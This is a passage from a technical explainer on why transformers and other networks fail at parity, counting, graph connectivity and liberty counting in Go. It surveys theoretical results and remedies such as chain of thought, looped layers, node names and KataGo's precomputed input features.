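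The theory concerns networks that read the whole string at once, and it describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the course of training. Training faces a further obstacle because the gradient for parity is weak in networks of any design.

A string has sensitivity zero if flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) of them at length N, once N is large enough. Here D is the number of values per token and L is the number of layers. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The proof assumes that position labels are fixed and that the network gives every answer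 with some minimum confidence.

The same theorem rules out the function that copies the first bit, which also has no string of sensitivity zero. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths, so zero volume cannot be the whole reason transformers have trouble with parity. The theorem may also apply only to long strings. The language model LLaMA 7B, which Hahn and Rofin use as an example of typical proportions, has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers, which makes the exponent about 59. N⁵⁹ is larger than the number of N-bit strings until N reaches roughly 535, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter strings for a network of that shape.

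Kövér and colleagues' transformers still had the wrong pattern of sensitivities after training on parity, but those trained on majority had the right one. Majority has an exponential number of strings with sensitivity zero, and the researchers conjecture that the weights that compute it do occupy a positive volume.

### Strings longer than those in training

Transformers can fail even to copy the first bit of a string when its length is unfamiliar. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. Accuracy was imperfect in each case, and after training on length 10 it was hardly better than guessing.

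The cause is again dilution. Suppose a head weights the first position 100 times as heavily as any other. With 10 symbols, the first gets 100/109 of the attention, or 92 percent. With 1,000 symbols, it gets 100/1,099, or 9 percent, and the other bits combined can outweigh it. Training on short strings does little to increase the ratio further.

Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by log n. A score of 1 then gives the first position n times the weight of any other, so it gets more than half the attention at every length. With this change, the transformers learned the task perfectly from every training length. For English-to-Vietnamese translation, they trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. The same change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 11.4 to 12.4.

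Scaling up attention scores does not solve parity, where no single position should get most of the attention. Hahn and Rofin note that their result still holds with larger scores, at least in the first layer. Any deviation from the exact solution eventually causes errors on longer strings. But if a model writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only a few symbols.

### Counting many kinds of token

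Parity is the last binary digit of a count, but a transformer can also have trouble with the full count, especially when it has to distinguish many kinds of token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token, and the embedding dimension is the length of that list. If the dimension is at least the vocabulary size, each kind of token can have its own entry in the list. Averaging the embeddings then gives the share of each kind, and multiplying by the number of tokens, n, gives exact counts.

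If a network has fewer dimensions than letters, the letters' embeddings cannot all be orthogonal. Suppose it has two dimensions for four letters and represents a as (1, 0), b as (0, 1), c as (−1, 0) and d as (0, −1). The strings aacc and bbdd both average to (0, 0), although aacc contains two a's and bbdd contains none.

A head can reduce this interference by attending more strongly to the letter it has to count. But *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that exact counting then requires weights that grow polynomially, and argues that this makes the method numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn. In experiments with transformers trained from scratch, accuracy dropped sharply once the vocabulary size exceeded the embedding dimension, as the theory predicted. It also collapsed when the test vocabulary was larger or the text longer than in training. Language models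 usually have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand embedding dimensions, so they are past this threshold.

Long inputs cause a separate problem in models that generate text. Such a model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token, a single list of numbers that has to hold everything relevant in the input. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that certain different inputs give last-token states that are arbitrarily close together. A model cannot respond differently to such inputs, so it makes mistakes when it has to count or copy.

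A head that spreads its attention evenly over a start token and n ones returns n/(n + 1), which is 0.98077 for 51 ones and 0.98113 for 52. A common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.0005 in this range and rounds both to the same value. These are the lowest two counts that collide. An actual model has many heads and can store a count in other ways, so it may handle longer inputs. But with limited precision, counts stored as averages become indistinguishable once they are large enough.

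Barbero and colleagues connect this to over-squashing in graph neural networks, where a fixed-size state has to summarise more and more points. They also show that a language model can lose sensitivity to particular input tokens.

### Letters inside tokens

Language models became known for miscounting the letters in words such as "strawberry". A model does not receive individual letters, because a tokenizer splits the text into fragments and gives the model a number for each. Averaging is an unlikely cause of the error, since the word has only ten letters.

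Suppose the program splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three embeddings, which don't specify how many r's each fragment contains. It can learn these counts only from texts that happen to reveal spelling, such as word lists or rhymes. To answer correctly, it has to recall the count for each fragment and then add 1, 0 and 2.

A model can miscount the letters in a word because it recalls the spelling wrongly, which stems from tokenization and the training data, or because the network adds up the letters wrongly. A tester can separate the two by writing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually makes each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the multi-letter tokens caused the error. If it still miscounts a long row of single letters, the limits on averages and precision are a better explanation.

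### Doubling the path with every layer

A transformer can trace a path by joining stretches it has already found, instead of following it one neighbour at a time. If one layer has computed which points lie within four steps of each other, the next can connect any two points that are both within four steps of a third, and so cover eight steps. The distance doubles with each layer, reaching about 2ᴸ steps after L layers, so a graph with n points needs about log₂ n layers.

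*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a complete construction in which 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough to decide whether a route joins two given points among n. For 100 points that is 32 layers, a depth that existing language models reach. The construction needs a very long input, however, with n² + n³ tokens plus a few more to name the two points, or just over a million tokens for 100 points.

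Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* that logarithmic depth is both necessary and sufficient. Lower bounds of this kind depend on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing that telling one long loop from two loops half as long takes a number of rounds proportional to log n when each processor holds only a small part of the graph. Telling the drawing of one loop of 24 dots from the drawing of two loops of 12 is a small instance of that problem.

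Adding attention heads is a poor substitute for adding layers. Rajaraman and colleagues applied their parity argument to a chain-following task that Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky devised. At each hop, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol that followed it. A transformer with a single attention layer and k heads cannot follow k + 1 hops.

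### Does training find the doubling method?

Sanford and colleagues also tested transformers on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about graphs. The transformers did well on many tasks and beat specialised graph neural networks. But we can't tell from a good score on connectivity which method a transformer used, because the shortcut that Abbe and colleagues found, counting the lines at each point, also scores well on random graphs.

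Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out when training produces the real method and when it produces the shortcut. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the most steps needed to get between any two connected points.

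The factor of 3 is possible because attention can extend a path twice in one layer. If every point has a list of all points within t steps, two points whose lists overlap are at most 2t steps apart. When one attends to the other and copies its list, the combined list includes points up to 3t steps away. Three layers cover 27 steps, which is more than enough for the loop of 24 dots because no two of its dots are more than 12 steps apart.

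Ye and colleagues proved that the outcome of training depends on whether most of the training graphs are within this range. Graphs within it push the weights towards the exact method, which amounts to computing powers of the table of connections, while graphs beyond it push them towards a rule based on the number of lines at each point. This makes sense because the exact method misses the longest connections on a graph that is too large, and the cruder rule can recover some of them.

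When the training graphs were kept within range, both the simplified design and standard transformers learned the exact method. The architecture was the same in both cases, so here the shortcut came from the data. The fixed depth still sets a limit, because even a network that has learned the method perfectly cannot connect points beyond its range.

Range does not explain every failure. The model that Abbe and colleagues trained on loop drawings failed on drawings with 14 or more dots, although two dots on a loop of 14 are at most seven steps apart, which two layers of the simplified transformer would cover. Their model received the drawing as a list of lines, so it had to do some extra work to find each dot's neighbours. But a more likely cause is that the loop drawings have no easy cases, so a half-learned method scores no better than a guess. Random graphs contain many pairs of points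 a step or two apart, and a network can get these right before it has learned to join longer stretches.

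## More steps, position labels and precomputed features as remedies

An experimenter can look for the cause of a failure by giving a network one extra resource and changing nothing else. If the failure disappears, the lack of that resource was part of the cause; otherwise, the resource was not enough by itself. A resource can help by letting the network express a property it could not express before, or by making a property it could already express easier to learn.

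### One small step after another

A machine that reads the string 10110 from left to right needs only one bit of memory to find its parity. The bit starts at 0 and flips whenever the machine reads a 1.

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last running bit is 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each running bit depends on only two symbols, the previous running bit and the next symbol of the string, however long the string is.

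Hahn and Rofin proved that writing down such intermediate states keeps the sensitivity of every step below a fixed bound. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, the loss around its final weights stayed fairly flat even for strings of about 300 bits, whereas it had grown steeper with length for transformers that had to give the answer at once. Much of the difficulty of parity therefore comes from the lack of intermediate steps.

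A similar procedure can test whether a drawing is connected. Suppose a drawing has six points, A to F, and the lines B–D, A–C, E–F and B–C. The procedure marks A, then repeatedly looks for a line with exactly one marked end and marks the other end. It marks C, then B, then D. No remaining line has exactly one marked end, but E and F are still unmarked, so the drawing is not connected. Adding the line A–D would close a loop through the four marked points without changing the result, because the procedure never marks a point twice.

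### Steps that a language model writes down

A language model can follow such a procedure by writing its intermediate results as text, which researchers call chain of thought. The model reads this text with the input each time it computes the next token, so the text works as memory.

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. This class includes parity but, if standard conjectures hold, excludes connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route joins two points. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that polynomially many written steps extend the range to everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, including connectivity.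 *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that the number of steps needed for connectivity must grow faster than log n. Written steps also make parity easier to learn, although a transformer can compute it without them.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) constructs a transformer that computes the parity of k chosen bits by writing k + 1 tokens. Amiri and colleagues proved that much shorter chains are impossible for transformers with hard attention. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) summarises these lower bounds as order n tokens for the parity of n bits and order E·log V tokens for finding a route in a directed graph with V points, E arrows and no loops. For 100 points and 300 arrows, the second bound is about 2,000 tokens, up to a constant factor.

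Tomlinson and colleagues use a different model of a transformer, which limits how much information can cross any cut through the text. To write each token, the transformer can use only a fixed-size summary of the part before the cut and a fixed number of single tokens from that part. They prove that finding a route in a graph with m arrows then requires writing a number of tokens at least proportional to m. They also give a method that searches the graph, writing down which points it has visited and which it still has to explore, and needs on the order of n² tokens for n points.

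Parity is easy in this model even without written steps, because the part before the cut only has to pass on "odd" or "even". Majority is hard, because the summary would have to contain a count. Attention heads, by contrast, can compute majority by averaging but have trouble with parity. The model doesn't limit the computation used to produce the summary, and the summary's fixed size rules out a finely graded average. The model's lower bounds therefore reflect limits on passing information and omit other difficulties that real transformers have.

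Tomlinson and colleagues tested two commercial models on graphs of 5 to 101 points, with 500 graphs for each size. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly always right, and the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. They then switched off the hidden reasoning and asked for visible steps in a fixed number of words. Fifty or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 were enough for near-perfect accuracy on 101-point graphs, so the hidden reasoning had been longer than necessary.

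A model may not follow a procedure even when one exists. GPT-5.2 was asked to decide by visible counting whether a string had more ones than zeros. It often declined to go through the symbols one by one, or jumped straight to a wrong total.

Ordinary code can carry out the steps instead. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked multimodal models pairs of counting questions about the same drawing. One pair was about the Euler number of a black-and-white picture, which local tests can add up, and its number of connected pieces. Another was about how many spanning trees a grid drawing has (ways to keep just enough lines to connect all its points) and how many routes join two corners without visiting a point twice. One drawing of 20 points has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 such routes, although counting routes is believed to be much harder on large drawings.

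Working in text, Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed the drawing perfectly in 115 of the 144 cases where its answer was wrong. Its success depended mainly on the size of the answer and much less on the kind of problem. When the correct answer was a million or more, it was exactly right in 2 of 292 cases. When Liu gave it an exact list of the lines and let it write a program, it answered 57 of 60 questions correctly on grids of up to 10 by 10 points. The main obstacle was then reading the picture. In a single look at large grids, the model missed 2.8 percent of the horizontal lines and 0.8 percent of the vertical ones, and one missing line can change the count. It read 86 of 96 grids perfectly when it also read a rotated copy and looked at close-ups wherever the two readings disagreed, compared with 57 when it read the upright picture twice.

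Extra steps must also be of the right kind. KataGo's search can take as many steps as the user allows, but each one plays another move and evaluates the resulting position with the same network. No step follows a group from stone to stone and records which stones it has visited. This explains why KataGo still chose a losing move in some ring positions even with a billion visits.

### Running the same layers again

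A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a larger input without any new weights. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this looping with written chain-of-thought steps by representing a computation as a graph of small operations. A chain of thought performs the operations one at a time, so its length grows with the total number of operations. A looped transformer can perform all the operations in one layer of the graph at once, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph has layers. For example, combining eight bits in pairs takes seven XOR operations in three layers, so a looped transformer needs three rounds, while a chain of thought needs about seven steps.

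Looping also has theoretical limits. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers with loops and blank extra tokens can solve the problems that parallel computers solve quickly. If standard conjectures hold, chain of thought can solve more problems, but it is slow because it must produce its tokens one after another.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer can recognise any regular language by repeating a block of layers about log n times on a string of n symbols, with the same weights for every length. A regular language is a pattern, such as parity, that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in a single reading. A 32-layer transformer can express these tasks for strings of up to 107 symbols, and an 80-layer one for strings of up to 440,000. In experiments on hard regular languages, the depth needed in training also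 grew like log n.

For connectivity, the same 80 layers are enough in theory for a graph of 2.1 billion points, but the construction would need roughly 10²⁸ extra tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) likewise doubles the distance covered with each round and uses a cubic number of extra tokens. Following a path one neighbour at a time avoids these tokens but takes as many rounds as the path has steps.

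Training may not find a repeatable step, and the best test is to train on small inputs and then run more rounds on larger ones. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and still computed it correctly on longer strings, unlike transformers. In 2021, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent convolutional networks on running parities of 32 bits and on mazes of 9 by 9 cells. The networks could solve longer strings and mazes of 13 by 13 cells when they ran for more rounds than in training. Members of the same group later found that performance broke down if the rounds continued for too long. They prevented this by giving the network the original problem again in every round and by training it to discourage steps useful only at a particular round.

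These results suggest that networks struggle with long paths partly because they have a fixed number of separately trained layers. A Go network with a looped block would have to learn how to pass a count along a group only once, instead of separately in every layer. But looping alone would make the error on rings worse, because counts would have more rounds to keep travelling around the ring.

### Names on a ring of six points

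Giving each point its own name stops this circulation. Suppose six points in a ring are named 1 to 6, and in every round each point keeps the smallest name that it or either of its two neighbours currently holds.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

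Only point 1 ends with its own name, so the figure has one piece. In two separate triangles, points 1 and 4 both end with their own names, so there are two pieces. Message passing cannot distinguish these figures when the points have no names.

To tell a loop from a line, the points have to pass on every name they have received. In the third round, point 1 of the six-point ring receives the name 4 from both sides, while in a line of six points no name ever reaches a point from two sides. The lists of names also give the right count. If each point adds one liberty, the ring has six, and after three rounds every point's list has six different names. The simple sum gives 7 and keeps growing.

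The same choice arises in Go, where Wu compares two definitions of a liberty count. One is the size of the set of empty points next to the group. The other is computed stone by stone, by adding the empty points beside each stone to the sums arriving from its neighbours and subtracting a correction when the same empty point touches the group from several sides. The second is easier to compute locally because it needs no record of the points already visited, and it agrees with the first on nearly every group in normal games.

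Names make it harder for a network to generalise because they are arbitrary, so one figure has many versions. Six names can be arranged around a ring in 60 ways, and 24 names in about 10²² ways. The network has to learn that all of these represent the same figure. Loukas's networks failed on new graphs once the names changed from one graph to the next, which fits this explanation.

A label computed from the figure itself avoids this problem. One example is the probability that a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour at each step, is back at its starting point after a given number of steps. After three steps this probability is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in a ring of six, however the dots are named. The difference shrinks on longer loops. After 12 steps, the probability is 924/4,096 on the loop of 24 dots and 926/4,096 on a loop of 12.

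Every point on a Go board has a fixed position, so a transformer that receives a position label with each token could spread one position through each group as its name. The token for each empty point could then record the names of the groups beside it, and the token for a stone could count the empty points that record its own group's name. This would count each liberty exactly once, even when the group forms a ring. The network would first have to spread the name along the whole group, however, and nothing in ordinary games rewards learning this method over a simpler one.

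### Whole-board averages in KataGo

KataGo supplements its local layers with global pooling (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). In two or three of its blocks and near its outputs, the network takes the average and maximum of some channels over the entire board. Another layer turns these values into one number per channel, which the network adds to that channel at every point.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains that a local decision in Go often depends on which player is ahead or on something far away, such as a ko fight in the opposite corner. In test runs of about two days, a version of KataGo without pooling needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength, so the lack of global context handicapped ordinary play.

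Pooling does not fix the liberty count of a ring, because it adds up contributions from every group. Suppose one channel marks liberties, and a black ring has 5 while the white group fighting it has 12. The average over the board reflects the total of 17, which would be the same if the two counts were swapped.

Attention is a stronger remedy for distance because it can select which distant points to combine. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer remained vulnerable to the ring attack. Ju and colleagues found that using some transformer blocks among convolutional ones reduced the losses. In late August 2026, the KataGo project announced that it would shortly switch to transformer networks for self-play, which generates its training games.

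### Liberty and ladder inputs

Wu's 2019 paper also lists facts that ordinary code computes and places in the network's input:

| Input | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Liberties | Stones whose group has exactly one, two or three |
| Ladders | Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one or two turns earlier, and moves that capture in one |
| Pass-alive areas | Areas that stay safe even if their owner never answers an attack |

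Without these inputs and two small adjustments for the end of the game, the network needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu, writing as lightvector, reported that networks have difficulty counting the liberties of large, sprawling groups but not those of small ones. When he supplied the counts as input, the blind spots for groups short of liberties disappeared, "at least as far as I can tell".

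Liberty counts did little for ladders, where the groups are small but the outcome can depend on a stone far away across empty space. Search could solve a ladder, but it had to solve it again in every variation. Marking ladders in the input fixed the common cases, but it made the program weaker in rare positions where a player should chase a failing ladder because the forcing moves kill another group on the far side of the board. The search spends less effort on the chase because the input already marks the ladder as a failure. Wu judged ordinary ladders to be at least 100 times more common than these positions and accepted the drawback.

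The liberty inputs are correct for rings because the code that computes them doesn't count any point twice, but they mark only groups with three or fewer liberties. A ring with 5 liberties and an enemy group with 12 are both unmarked, so the network has to judge the race between them itself. An attacker fills one liberty per turn, so a group with three left survives for about five more moves, counting both players' moves. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo's last chance to win came on average more than six moves before the capture. If that figure also counts both players' moves, the inputs tend to mark the ring only after KataGo's last chance to win has passed.

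The marks should still correct the network's estimate in the last few moves, yet KataGo often stayed confident until one move before it lost the ring. Miscounting eyes would explain this. A group with only two liberties is safe if both are eyes, so a network that counts a ring's single eye twice would not treat the small liberty count as a danger.

The pass-alive areas are the only input with information about eyes, and they mark only groups that are unconditionally safe. A ring with one eye is unmarked, but so are many groups that live as long as their owner answers the opponent's threats, which makes a missing mark weak evidence of danger.

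Exact liberty counts above three would be easy to add as inputs, and would show whether the network's own counting causes its errors in plain capturing races. A general input for eyes would be much harder to write. In the two-headed dragon, points that look like false eyes keep the group alive, and in many fights the value of an eye depends on which groups surround it. Code that handled only the usual cases would mislead the network in rare positions, as the ladder input does.
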